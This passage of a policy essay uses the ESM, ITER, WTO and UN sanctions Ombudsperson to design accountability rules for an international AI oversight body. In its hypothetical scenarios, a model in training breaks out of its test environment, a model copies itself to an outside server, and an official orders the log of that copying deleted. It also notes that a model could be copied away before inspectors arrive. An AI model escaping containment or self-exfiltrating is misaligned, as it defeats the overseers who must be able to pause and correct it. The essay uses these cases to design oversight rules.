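The Bundestag's power over the German minister does not extend to the ESM's managing director. The governors appoint the managing director for five years, renewable once, and can end the appointment at any time by 80 per cent of the votes cast. They do not need grounds, so the managing director has no protection of the kind the ILO tribunal demanded for Bustani. Germany can block a dismissal alone, and smaller shareholders can do so together. Germany's act does not list the choice or dismissal of the managing director among the decisions that need the Bundestag's approval, so the finance minister can normally cast that vote without a mandate.

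The governors failed to agree on a new managing director before Klaus Regling, who had led the ESM since it opened, left in October 2022. After months of talks, the last two candidates, Pierre Gramegna of Luxembourg and João Leão of Portugal, withdrew in September because neither could get 80 per cent of the votes. Regling's deputy, Christophe Frankel, ran the fund from October until Gramegna, who had returned as a candidate, took over in December. At the time, France had slightly more than 20 per cent of the votes, enough to block a candidate alone, as Germany could. New members have since reduced France's share to 19.9 per cent, but France could still block a candidate if Croatia stayed away from the vote.

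The damage was small because the deputy could continue existing business and no large rescue was under way. The 80 per cent rule protects an incumbent only until the term ends. After that, a blocking minority can only leave the post without a permanent holder.

Parliaments do receive a report on the ESM written by its auditors rather than by a minister. The governors appoint five auditors, including two from national audit offices and one from the European Court of Auditors. The auditors may not take instructions from anyone and can read any document they need. They report every year to the governors, who must make the report available to national parliaments. Their main job is to check that the accounts are in order, which is much narrower than judging whether a loan was wise. An AI body's auditors could report in the same way on whether the secretariat followed its own testing procedures.

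### Dahl's doubt and Moravcsik's reply

Robert Dahl, an American political theorist, would have doubted that arrangements like these make an international body democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that citizens have little influence over foreign policy even in long-established democracies, because the issues are remote and hard to understand, and small groups of leaders usually decide them. Delegating decisions to an international body moves them further from citizens. To control such a body, citizens would need international parties, public debate and competing candidates, and Dahl saw little prospect of any of these. An international body also covers a larger population, so each vote carries less weight and more people will lose from any given decision. He thought some international organisations might still be worth having, but that their supporters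 should count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage.

Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who studies the European Union, replied in *Is There a "Democratic Deficit" in World Politics?* (2004) that critics judge international bodies by a standard no national government meets. Democracies routinely leave decisions to courts, central banks and regulators that voters cannot dismiss, sometimes because these institutions protect the general public better than a legislature under pressure from a well-organised interest. International bodies have small budgets and few staff, and usually need the agreement of many elected governments. Moravcsik added that they mostly handle subjects voters care little about, so few people would use extra opportunities to participate.

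The Bundestag's control over the ESM supports Moravcsik. German legislators had to approve each loan and a court protected their access to information, which gave them more control than they have over their own central bank. But Greece's experience supports Dahl. Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum on 5 July 2015, and eight days later their government accepted a programme much like the one they had rejected. Greece and Germany both had a veto in the ESM, but Greece had far less control over the result because without an agreement it would run out of money, while Germany would keep its own.

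Moravcsik's comparison with regulators suits the routine inspection of AI companies. It is less convincing for an order to shut down a country's largest training run, which voters would notice. It also assumes that the governments in the council are elected.

### A pause within 24 hours

Suppose an AI body's inspectors find that a model in training is breaking out of its test environment. The treaty gives the council 24 hours to approve a pause, and the evidence is a classified test log.

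Under a rule like Germany's, the full parliament would have to read the evidence, debate it and vote within a day. In August 2015 the Bundestag interrupted its summer recess to approve a loan to Greece, and it voted five days after the finance ministers had agreed the terms. That was fast for a parliament, but at that pace the delegate would have to vote no before parliament had decided, and under consensus the pause would fail even if every legislator would have supported it. Under a rule like Denmark's, the minister could vote for the pause unless a majority on the committee objected in time.

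The outcome reverses if the pause takes effect at once and the council votes only on lifting it. Without parliament's approval, a delegate under a German-style rule must then vote against lifting it, so the pause continues. A rule that requires a no vote unless parliament approves always favors the treaty's default, meaning whatever happens if the vote fails. Legislators who copy the German act without checking that default might bind their delegate to a vote that lets dangerous training restart or keeps a mistaken pause in force.

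The case for a small committee is stronger here than it was in 2012. The judges rejected the argument from urgency partly because financial rescues take a long time to prepare, whereas an alarming log may appear without warning. Their other objections would still apply. The committee would need deputies who can be reached at night, members from each party in proportion to its seats, and security clearances arranged in advance. It would also need its own technical adviser, or it would hear only the government's account of what the log means.

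The bond-purchase exception suggests how long the secrecy should last. If news of a planned pause got out, somebody could copy the model to another site before the inspectors arrived, so the committee could reasonably meet in secret until the order took effect. The full parliament should then learn that the committee had acted. The log might have to stay secret longer, perhaps until the company had repaired the weakness it revealed, but the committee could still publish its vote and general reasons. A treaty that adopted the intelligence agencies' third party rule, as MIRI's November draft suggests for some information, would also need an exception for such committees.

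A mandate given in advance might work better still. A parliament could authorise its delegate, for one year at a time, to approve any pause of up to fourteen days if two inspectors from different countries certify that a model has shown one of a list of dangerous behaviours. Legislators can debate that list in public without seeing a classified log. The ordinary rule would apply to any extension, and the parliament would have two weeks to decide, or thirty days under MIRI's emergency power over the training limits. The delegate might stretch the list to cover doubtful cases, so the committee should receive the log the same day and be able to instruct the delegate to seek an end to the pause.

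### A legislature that cannot refuse

Mandates depend on a parliament being able to say no to its own government. China's National People's Congress operates under the leadership of the Communist Party, which also directs the government. If the Congress had to approve each of China's votes in an AI council, the party leadership would in effect be instructing itself.

A parliament can be independent even if it never refuses its government. The Bundestag has approved every ESM loan that the government put to it, but about sixty members of Chancellor Merkel's own parliamentary group voted against the Greek loan in 2015 and kept their seats. Ministers who expect such a revolt have a reason to negotiate terms that their parliament will accept, while the Chinese leadership does not have to worry about a comparable revolt.

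The difference would also affect bargaining. A German minister can tell other governments that the Bundestag will not accept a proposal, and they have reason to believe it. The Chinese government could have its Congress pass a resolution against a proposal it disliked and then present it as a constraint. Other members could not easily show that the constraint was invented, so a treaty that gave special weight to national mandates would favor a government that controls its legislature.

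The United States, the other member of the November draft's council, has an independent legislature but no system like Denmark's or Germany's. Congress has passed many laws telling the Treasury to instruct the American directors at the World Bank and the IMF to oppose particular kinds of loan. These laws are standing instructions, and Congress does not approve individual votes. Presidents dispute how far such laws can bind them. In 2009 President Obama said he would not treat some of these laws as limiting his ability to negotiate. Congress cannot remove a cabinet secretary by a vote of no confidence, so its main recourse against a delegate who ignores an instruction is to withhold money.

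A two-member AI council could therefore have one delegate under loose legislative control and another under none. The treaty could still require the body's auditors to send the same report to both legislatures and to publish a version without secrets. Members of the US Congress could then question their government if it was protecting a director-general. If China was protecting the director-general, the National People's Congress would have the report, but the pressure would have to come from other governments.

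## Outside assessors and national budgets: the ITER fusion project

The US Congress has no mandate like the Bundestag's, but it can refuse to pay for an international project. In 2014 a senator threatened to cut off US funding for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. ITER's seven members are the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. An independent assessor examines ITER's management every two years, a check that MIRI's drafts lack. In 2013 the assessor advised the members to replace the director-general early, but they did not do so until March 2015, about three months before his term was due to end.

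### A director-general without command of the builders

Under the ITER Agreement, attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), a Council of the members appoints the director-general for five years and can extend the term once, by up to five more. The Council can also replace a director-general, a power that the OPCW's treaty did not mention. All three decisions require unanimity, as do decisions on the total budget, the division of costs, the main management structure and the admission of new members, so each member can veto any of them. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has kept its place in ITER despite EU sanctions, so it still has this veto.

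The members must try to reach consensus on most other matters, including the annual budget and senior appointments. If they fail, they can vote, with votes weighted by contribution.

Europe pays almost half the cost of construction, and the other six members pay equal shares of about 9 per cent. Members contribute mostly components rather than cash. Each has a domestic agency that orders parts from its own companies, and these agencies are responsible for 90 per cent of the project's value, according to *The ITER Project*, the director-general's testimony to Congress (Bigot 2016). The members chose this arrangement because they all wanted their industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor. Factories in six countries made the superconducting cable for the magnets, and Korea and Europe each built part of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fuel.

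The director-general must ensure that the parts are good enough and fit together, but the agencies that supply them take orders from their own governments. Science (2014) reported that when agencies quarrelled with headquarters, some had their Council delegates pressure the managers without telling the managers first. The governments that judged the director-general were therefore also his suppliers, and they could have caused some of the delays they blamed on him.

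### The auditors and the assessor

The ITER Agreement contains two independent checks, one of which is a Financial Audit Board with one auditor from each member. The auditors serve three-year terms, renewable once, may not take instructions from anybody, and report only to the Council. They check that spending was lawful and within the budget, and that financial management was sound. But they audit the accounts of the central organisation, and the domestic agencies control their own costs. The Council would therefore learn little from a clean audit about most of the project's cost.

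The other check is the management assessor, whom the Council appoints every two years to judge whether the organisation is well run. The assessor is also independent and has full access to staff, books and records. The Council decides what each assessment covers, and the director-general can request an extra one.

Neither appointment is on the list of decisions that need unanimity. A government that wanted to protect the director-general could veto a replacement, but it could block an investigation on its own only if the weighted voting rules gave it enough votes. This combination is useful for any body whose members insist on a veto over dismissal, because investigators can still collect evidence and the protecting government then has to defend its veto against that evidence.

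The Agreement does not require anyone to publish the assessment, however, or set the Council a deadline for acting on it.

### The 2013 assessment

The first two assessments were critical. An Indian team raised many of the same management problems in 2011 that the third assessment found two years later, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, led the third. His two colleagues, Charles Shank and T. J. Glauthier, were also American, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). National bias is an unlikely explanation for the third team's main criticisms, even though its members all came from one member country, because the Indian team had found many of the same problems.

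Madia's team warned in its October 2013 report that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The leadership was weak and lacked urgency, there was no realistic schedule, and headquarters did not treat the domestic agencies' success as its own. The project had too many senior managers, partly because the members had agreed to share out posts by nationality in proportion to funding.

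Madia's team also criticised the Council that had hired it. The team said that politics often swayed the delegates' votes and that they acted only when everyone agreed, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The Agreement lets the Council decide many questions by weighted vote, so the delegates were often waiting for unanimity by choice. The boards of the World Bank and the IMF also tend to avoid votes. The team told the Council to behave like a board of directors and take action.

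The outside assessment made eleven recommendations, including a realistic schedule, fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy and closer alignment between headquarters and the domestic agencies. Two others were to hold the director-general accountable for resolving conflicts and to choose a new director-general faster.

Osamu Motojima, the director-general, said he agreed with all of them. But it was hard to tell how much of the trouble was his fault. He complained that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best people regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, the American who became chair of the Council in January 2014, said Motojima had been free to appoint them but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Iotti also acknowledged that some of the obstacles were outside Motojima's control.

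On 13 February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation. ITER (2014) announced the decision in a short press release that did not describe the findings. The Council also restricted the report to a small number of senior managers and Council members. Iotti explained that outsiders might take the report as proof of a major failure. By 5 March, *The New Yorker* had published the executive summary on its website, and Fusion Power Associates, an American group, was offering the report to anyone who asked.

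The leak came after the Council had accepted the recommendations, so it could not have influenced that decision. But it let legislators compare the Council's promises with the assessor's criticisms. Without the leak, governments could have told their parliaments that reforms were under way and left out the reasons, as the press release did.

### The power of the purse

In April 2014 the Obama administration was asking Congress for $150 million for ITER for 2015, down from the $199 million approved for 2014. The Department of Energy represents the United States on the Council, and Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the department, threatened to delete the whole sum. She told the energy secretary that this might be a chance "to experience the power of the purse". His deputy assured her that the department had bluntly told ITER's managers to carry out every recommendation.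 In May, Iotti met the Senate's appropriations staff and was disappointed that they would not accept how long the reforms would take.

Congress had its own reason to want a reliable schedule. AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program* explains that without one, the Department of Energy could not set a firm cost for the American share. In 2014 the GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the department formally propose the steps needed to set a reliable schedule.

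Legislators kept pressing ITER after Motojima left. The spending law for 2016 required the energy secretary to recommend by 2 May whether the United States should stay in the project. A congressional appropriations committee proposed no funding for it, according to Fusion Power Associates. On 20 April the new director-general, Bernard Bigot, testified before a House subcommittee. The Agreement makes the director-general responsible only to the Council, so he had no duty to answer to one member's legislature, but refusing would have been risky while American funding was in doubt.

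At the hearing, Bigot described a new review by fourteen experts whom the Council had chosen. The review was not yet public, so legislators heard its findings from the person whose work it examined. He did report an unfavorable finding, that the new schedule had no allowance for things going wrong and could not yet be considered reliable.

In *US Participation in the ITER Project* (2016), the US Department of Energy weighed the improvements under Bigot against several years of inadequate performance before him. It recommended that the United States stay in the project through the 2018 budget year and then reassess.

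Congress's influence is hard to judge. The Council accepted the recommendations two months before Feinstein's threat, but ITER's leaders already feared that members might withdraw their funding, and the United States had threatened to do so more than once. Feinstein's threat probably had more effect on whether the Council carried out the recommendations than on its decision to accept them. Iotti said the difference from 2011 was the Council's attitude, but he chaired the Council and was unlikely to give a senator the credit.

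### Replacing Motojima

The director-general had by custom been Japanese. Japan had received the right to name the first one as consolation for losing the reactor to Europe, and the members extended the privilege when they appointed Motojima in 2010. Japan had a veto, so the members needed its consent to end this arrangement and hire someone from another country.

The members chose Bigot, a French nuclear official, who took office in March 2015, seventeen months after the assessor had called for a quicker change. Motojima's five-year term was due to end that June. The members mostly waited for the term to run out, so ITER is weak evidence that a council can dismiss its chief official by unanimity. If the assessment had come in the first year of his term, they would have had to persuade Japan to give up its director-general with four years left.

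Bigot wrote in *Nuclear physics*, a comment article, that he took the post only on condition that he had full authority over the whole project and that every member accepted his action plan. The domestic agencies remained legally separate, but their heads joined him and his deputies on a board that met at least monthly to settle disputes. A reserve fund paid for design changes. The European agency replaced its own director in the same month.

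These powers made it fairer to hold Bigot responsible for the results, but they may also have made staff more cautious. Claessens (2022), who was ITER's head of communications, writes that Bigot dismissed him 23 days after taking office, without any cause specified in his contract, and told him the dismissal had nothing to do with his competence. Claessens is an interested party and had half expected a new chief to bring in his own people. But assessors depend on staff talking openly, and ITER's staff are on contracts of up to five years under a director-general who appoints them.

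### Cost and schedule since the reform

When the project began in earnest in 2006, the members expected to finish the reactor in 2016. By 2014 a more realistic date was about 2023, a slip of seven years in eight. In 2016 Bigot's team set a new schedule, with a start in 2025 and full operation in 2035. In 2024 his successor, Pietro Barabaschi, replaced it with a schedule in which research starts in 2034 and full operation in 2039, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. Over those eight years the start slipped by nine years and full operation by four. The delay to full operation is probably the fairer measure, because the new plan starts with a more complete machine.

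Costs also rose. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) puts the original estimate at $10 billion, with $5.2 billion added in 2016 and another $5.2 billion in 2024. It puts the American share at $6.5 billion, at least twice the department's 2008 estimate after adjusting for inflation.

ITER's management blamed the pandemic, the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind components, and defects in the vacuum vessel and cooling pipes. Much of this was outside Bigot's control, and some of the components came from contracts older than his appointment. But Science's *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost* (2016) reports that that year's reviewers had warned that 2025 was feasible only with another €4.6 billion, which they considered too much to hope for. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* recounts that the project's leaders first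 admitted in 2020 that they would miss 2025. They had no agreed replacement date until 2024, so the project again lacked a credible schedule, one of the main faults Madia's team had found in 2013.

The latest results are better. ITER (2025) reports that its schedule and cost indices were both above 1.0 in 2024 and 2025. The schedule index is the planned value of the completed work divided by the planned value of the work due by then. The cost index divides that same value of completed work by what the work actually cost. If managers planned €100 million of work for a year, finished work valued at €105 million and spent €100 million, both indices would be 1.05. But both measure progress against the 2024 plan. A director-general who persuades the council to accept an easier plan can raise the schedule index without speeding up the work, so an outside assessor should check the plan before anyone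 uses it to judge the official.

Outsiders can verify the reactor's assembly more easily. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early. They installed the seventh in late November, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

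The assessors were good at finding problems in 2011, 2013 and 2016, but the Council acted fully on their advice only once. Changing the director-general improved management but did not produce a reactor by 2025. Nobody can say how much worse the delays would have been if Motojima had stayed.

### Whose money counts

Critics object that budget pressure makes officials accountable mainly to the countries that pay most, which is only partly true of ITER. Europe pays five times as much as the United States, but as host it is the only member with no right to withdraw. China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea each pay the same share as the United States and supply parts the reactor needs, so any of them could have made a similar threat. The United States had a legislature that voted on the money every year and was willing to refuse it.

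The treaty also did not allow the withdrawal that Congress was threatening. No member could give notice until October 2017, when the Agreement would have been in force for ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. But the treaty provided no way to make Congress appropriate the money.

The other members also benefited from the reforms that Madia's team recommended, since they all wanted a working reactor and a realistic schedule. But appropriators have other aims. The committee that proposed ending ITER's funding in 2016 complained that the project was crowding out American science, and no director-general could have satisfied that complaint by managing better.

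Publishing the assessor's findings would spread influence more evenly among legislatures. A legislature with little money at stake can still question its own minister if it has the same report as Congress. A legislature can also commission its own report, as the European Parliament did in 2013 when it hired the consultancy Ernst & Young. That inquiry covered Europe's domestic agency, which ITER's own auditors did not audit. Ernst & Young described the agency's decision-making as "cumbersome" and "ill-adapted", according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013).

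### Punishing the project

The other objection is that a budget cut hurts the project more than the official. Before Congress had decided on the $150 million, the head of the American ITER office warned that so low a sum would delay the project further. The same office had included $1 billion in its estimate for an expected delay of three to four years, or roughly $250 million to $330 million a year. At that rate, if withholding $150 million delayed the reactor by five to seven months, the delay would cost the United States as much as it had withheld, and it would still owe the contribution.

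The cuts also fell on the wrong official. The Congressional Research Service reports that the American ITER budget, in 2023 dollars, was $255 million in 2014, when Motojima was in charge and the assessor had just condemned the management. It fell to $192 million in 2015, $147 million in 2016 and $62 million in 2017, after reviewers had praised Bigot's reforms. It recovered to $280 million by 2020. Budget politics probably explains much of this, but the pattern is nearly the opposite of a penalty for poor management.

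Defenders of legislative control over funding can answer that a believable threat to cut money may work without an actual cut, and that a single government had no other penalty while dismissal required unanimity. Congress also had an independent assessment, unlike the governments that feared losing the American contribution when they voted on Bustani. A better design would attach conditions that do not stop the work. A legislature could release the money on time but require the director-general to testify, or it could withhold only the funds for headquarters' travel and new senior posts until the council has answered the assessor.

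Withholding funds would be much more dangerous for an AI inspectorate than for ITER. Every ITER member wants the reactor, so a member that delays it also harms itself. A government whose companies face inspection might gain from cutting the inspectors' budget, and could present the cut as a protest against bad management. The treaty should therefore protect the inspection budget from annual disputes and let legislatures put conditions only on other spending.

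ITER's use of an outside assessor would transfer more easily to an AI body, with some changes. Two years between assessments is too long when a director-general can order pauses overnight, so the assessor should also review each emergency order soon after it is issued. The council should have to publish a summary of each assessment and reply to each recommendation by a fixed date. The assessor would need access to the national agencies as well as the secretariat, because an AI body would depend on governments to count chips and enforce orders. The director-general should not be blamed for missing a data centre that a government failed to report.

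## Letting a decision stand unless all members object: the WTO and the UN sanctions Ombudsperson

Any single member of ITER could have kept its director-general in office. Under reverse consensus, one member's objection cannot block a proposal, which passes unless every member rejects it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members negotiate and enforce the rules of international trade, has adopted its rulings this way since 1995. A UN sanctions committee began using a version of the method in 2011.

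### How trade rulings became automatic

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, preceded the WTO. When one government accused another of breaking the treaty, a small panel, usually of trade diplomats, heard the case and wrote a report. The report had legal force only if the member governments adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it by objecting.

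Losing governments used this veto less than one might expect. WTO's *GATT disputes* counts 136 reports between 1948 and 1995, of which the members adopted 96. The accused government blocked 28, about a fifth of the total, and the other 12 failed for various reasons. Governments probably accepted most defeats because they expected to bring complaints of their own later. But from 1990 to 1995, the members adopted only 11 of 27 reports. The count also leaves out cases that governments never brought because they expected a veto, and nobody can tell how many panels softened a report to get it adopted.

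The WTO's members decide disputes together in a Dispute Settlement Body. They normally act by consensus, but the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* applies reverse consensus at four stages of a case:

1. A government asks for a panel. The accused government can block the first request, but at the next meeting the members must create the panel unless they all agree not to.
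2. The panel reports. The members must adopt the report within sixty days unless they all reject it or one of the two sides appeals.
3. The Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats, hears the appeal with three of its judges. The members must adopt its report within thirty days unless they all reject it.
4. If the loser does not comply in a reasonable time, the winner can ask to impose trade sanctions worth as much as the harm it has suffered. The members must agree unless they all refuse, although the loser can take the amount to arbitration.

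The WTO's *A unique contribution* explains that a government can stop a ruling only by persuading every other member, including the opponent that has just won. No government has ever done so.

The council's veto over routine changes in MIRI's November draft sounds similar but works quite differently, because either member can cast it alone.

### An appeal court with no judges

The WTO's founders did not extend reverse consensus to the appointment of Appellate Body judges, who serve four years and can serve a second term. The treaty requires members to fill vacancies as they arise, but only by ordinary consensus. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one of the three judges needed to hear a case was left, and her term ended a year later.

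Losing governments regained their old veto once the appeals court had no judges. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and without judges an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The United States made one in October 2020, after a panel had ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods. In Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the director of the WTO's legal affairs division puts the number of such appeals at 25, with four over the past year.

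The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their authority by creating obligations that no government had agreed to, missing their ninety-day deadline, and treating their earlier rulings as binding precedents. Reverse consensus made this complaint harder to settle, because rulings took effect automatically and a government that thought the judges had gone too far could not block them. The members could overturn an interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they have never done so. A dissatisfied government could still block only the appointment or reappointment of judges.

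Refusing a judge a second term can hold the judge accountable for what they have done, but blocking all appointments punishes candidates who have not yet decided a case and every government that needs the court.

On 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. It was the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, having listed 56 examples of overreach at the previous month's meeting. The same day, Brazil asked for a panel on two sets of additional American duties, of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States objected, which an accused government may do once. If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead unless every member objects, and Brazil will not object to its own request. If Brazil then wins,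 the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

The WTO's founding treaty allows votes on many subjects when consensus fails, but not in the Dispute Settlement Body. Some trade lawyers have argued that the members could get around this by voting in the General Council, where the same governments sit. The members have not tried this, and they rarely vote on anything. Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* recounts that in February 2025 a handful of members blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's treaties.

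Governments that still want appeals have built a substitute. WTO rules let two governments in a dispute agree to arbitration, and 61 members have promised in advance to use it for appeals among themselves. WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that this arrangement has resolved two appeals so far. The WTO's director-general argues that the promise matters more than the number of appeals, because the participants have given up blocking rulings against one another by appealing to a court that can't hear the case. She adds that over two years, WTO members brought 22 new disputes, adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and settled eight other disputes themselves. The dispute system has therefore survived the court's collapse. But the arbitration binds only governments that volunteer for it, and the United States has not joined.

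### Six months without a director-general

Ordinary consensus also left the WTO without a director-general. Roberto Azevêdo left the post at the end of August 2020, a year before his term was due to end. The members could not agree which of his four deputies should stand in for him, so the four ran the secretariat together.

In October the three ambassadors in charge of the selection reported that Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former Nigerian finance minister, had the broadest support. The United States preferred Yoo Myung-hee, South Korea's trade minister, and objected. The members' procedure allowed a vote as a last resort, but they postponed the decision. In February 2021 Yoo withdrew, the new US administration dropped the objection, and the members appointed Okonjo-Iweala, who started on 1 March.

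The vacancy did little damage because a WTO director-general has few powers over governments. A vacancy would do more damage at an AI body if its treaty let only the director-general issue emergency orders.

A veto over appointments also tempts governments to renew a term too soon. In November 2024 the WTO's members gave Okonjo-Iweala a second term nine months before her first was due to end, and many observers thought they were rushing to do so before Donald Trump returned to the White House. The OPCW's members had also renewed Bustani's term early, two years before they dismissed him.

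### Kadi and the sanctions list

The UN committee that uses a form of reverse consensus keeps a list of people and organisations it associates with al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Governments must freeze the assets of those listed and stop them from travelling. The committee has the same fifteen members as the Security Council and decides by consensus, so for its first decade a single objection was enough to keep a name on the list. The government that had proposed the name was often a member of the committee. The people on the list could not see the evidence or speak to the committee.

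One of them was Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee listed in October 2001. He could not sue the United Nations, which has immunity, so he sued the European Union, which had frozen his assets to comply with the listing. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze on his assets because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The judges did not rule on the Security Council's own decision, but their judgment meant EU governments would have to disobey either the Council or their own court. Other listed people could bring the same case.

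In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official to whom people on the list can apply for removal. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, which still needed consensus to remove a name. The EU's General Court pointed to this weakness when it ruled for Kadi again in September 2010. In June 2011 the Council changed the default.

The Ombudsperson now spends several months collecting information from governments, then questions the applicant and passes on the applicant's answers. In a report to the committee, the Ombudsperson considers whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. The name stays on the list if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it. If the recommendation is to remove it, the sanctions end sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep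 them.

If the members disagree, however, any of them can have the matter sent to the Security Council itself, where the five permanent members have a veto. The sanctions continue while the Council considers the matter, and the wording does not make clear what happens if sixty days pass without a decision. A permanent member determined to keep somebody on the list could therefore refer the case and then veto the removal. No government used this route against Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, in her five years of service. A government that did so would have to defend to the whole Council a listing that an independent official had found baseless.

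| Decision | What happens if members disagree |
|---|---|
| Adopting a panel report under GATT | It has no legal force |
| Adopting an Appellate Body report at the WTO | It takes effect |
| Appointing an Appellate Body judge | The seat stays empty |
| Removing a name from the UN list, before 2011 | The name stays |
| Removing a name on the Ombudsperson's advice, since 2011 | The name comes off after sixty days, unless a member refers the case to the Security Council |

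The committee took Kadi off the list in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case. By late 2021, 88 requests had completed the process, and 65 of them had succeeded and 23 had failed (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021). The office later reported 108 completed cases and four pending (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024).

The 74 per cent success rate may have causes other than the new default. Governments had added many names hastily after the attacks of September 2001, and the people with the best cases probably applied first. In an earlier report, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson recorded 57 successes in 74 cases, so only eight of the next fourteen applicants succeeded. Stronger evidence that the default mattered is that names came off the list without anyone having to persuade the government that had listed them.

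The European Court of Justice still thought in 2013 that the process fell short of proper judicial protection. The Ombudsperson is not a court and sees classified evidence only if governments agree to share it. People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot apply to the Ombudsperson.

### Immunity, its waiver and the Jam case

The committee relied on governments to freeze Kadi's money, so he could sue over what they did. A person harmed directly by an international body usually cannot sue anyone.

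Governments grant immunity to the officials of a shared body so that no single country's judges can control it. The immunity normally covers official acts, and the organisation can waive it because it exists for the organisation's benefit. Under the UN's convention of 1946, the Secretary-General must waive a staff member's immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. Only the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's immunity. If an AI body copied this rule and its council worked by consensus, one government friendly to the director-general could block both dismissal and a waiver of immunity.

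The best-known recent challenge to immunity is *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2019. The corporation is the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. In 2008 it lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local fishers and farmers said the plant had polluted their air and water. The corporation's own complaints office found that the corporation had supervised the project poorly, but the residents got no remedy, so in 2015 they sued in Washington.

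A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments in American courts over their commercial activities. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that the same limit applies to international organisations. The residents still lost, because lower courts decided that their case was essentially about conduct in India rather than in the United States, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear it again.

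*Jam* would be little use against an AI body, because an order to pause a training run is an exercise of public authority, not commerce. Under the ruling, a treaty can also still grant wider immunity, as the UN's does. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about ten thousand people, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims. Its convention requires it to provide a way to settle private claims, but an American appeals court held in 2016 that the UN is immune even if it fails to do so.

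A company ordered to stop training could follow Kadi's example and sue the government that enforced the order. People harmed because the director-general ignored a warning would have no government to sue, because none would have enforced anything. A complaints channel inside the body may be the only one open to them, or to anyone outside the secretariat who knows of misconduct. The Gujarat residents had such a channel, and its findings supported them, but there was no rule that the findings would take effect unless someone with authority overruled them.

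### A suspension that takes effect by itself

Suppose an AI body has a council of fifteen and an inspector-general, who investigates the secretariat rather than AI companies. An engineer outside the secretariat reports that the director-general ordered a testing team to delete a log showing that a model had copied itself to an outside server. The inspector-general finds a backup of the log and the message ordering its deletion. The treaty could set the following timetable for what happens next.

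- On day 0 the director-general receives the draft findings and has ten days to answer them.
- On day 10 the inspector-general sends the final report, with the answer attached, to every council member.
- For two weeks the council can question both of them, and any member can propose rejecting the report.
- On day 24, unless all fifteen members have voted to reject it, the director-general goes on paid suspension and a deputy takes over.
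- By day 114 an independent panel decides whether the misconduct took place. If it did not, the director-general returns to work.

The final decision on removal also needs a default. If the panel upholds the findings but removal requires ordinary consensus, one member that supports the director-general can return them to office despite proven misconduct. Under reverse consensus, the appointment would end unless every member voted to keep it. This rule is severe, but by then the official would have had the hearing before an impartial body that the tribunal in Bustani's case required.

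A government that wants to protect the director-general loses the most under this timetable. Even in the two-member council of MIRI's November draft, neither the United States nor China could prevent a suspension alone. Smaller states would gain, because they could let a suspension happen without voting against an official whom a great power supports. The engineer would also gain, because the complaint could no longer fail simply because the council never considered it.

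Governments would also find it easier to avoid responsibility for the council's decisions. A minister could tell parliament that her country had never voted to suspend anyone, and another could blame the fourteen other members for failing to reject a bad report. The council should therefore record each member's position on day 24, even if no one has called for a vote.

### Too hard to reverse

Under reverse consensus, a government that supports the official can no longer block a suspension on its own, but a single hostile government can keep one in place by refusing to join the others in rejecting the findings, even if they are baseless. If each of fifteen members independently had a 0.9 probability of voting to reject a baseless report, the probability that all fifteen would do so is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. An innocent director-general would therefore stay suspended in roughly four cases out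 of five.

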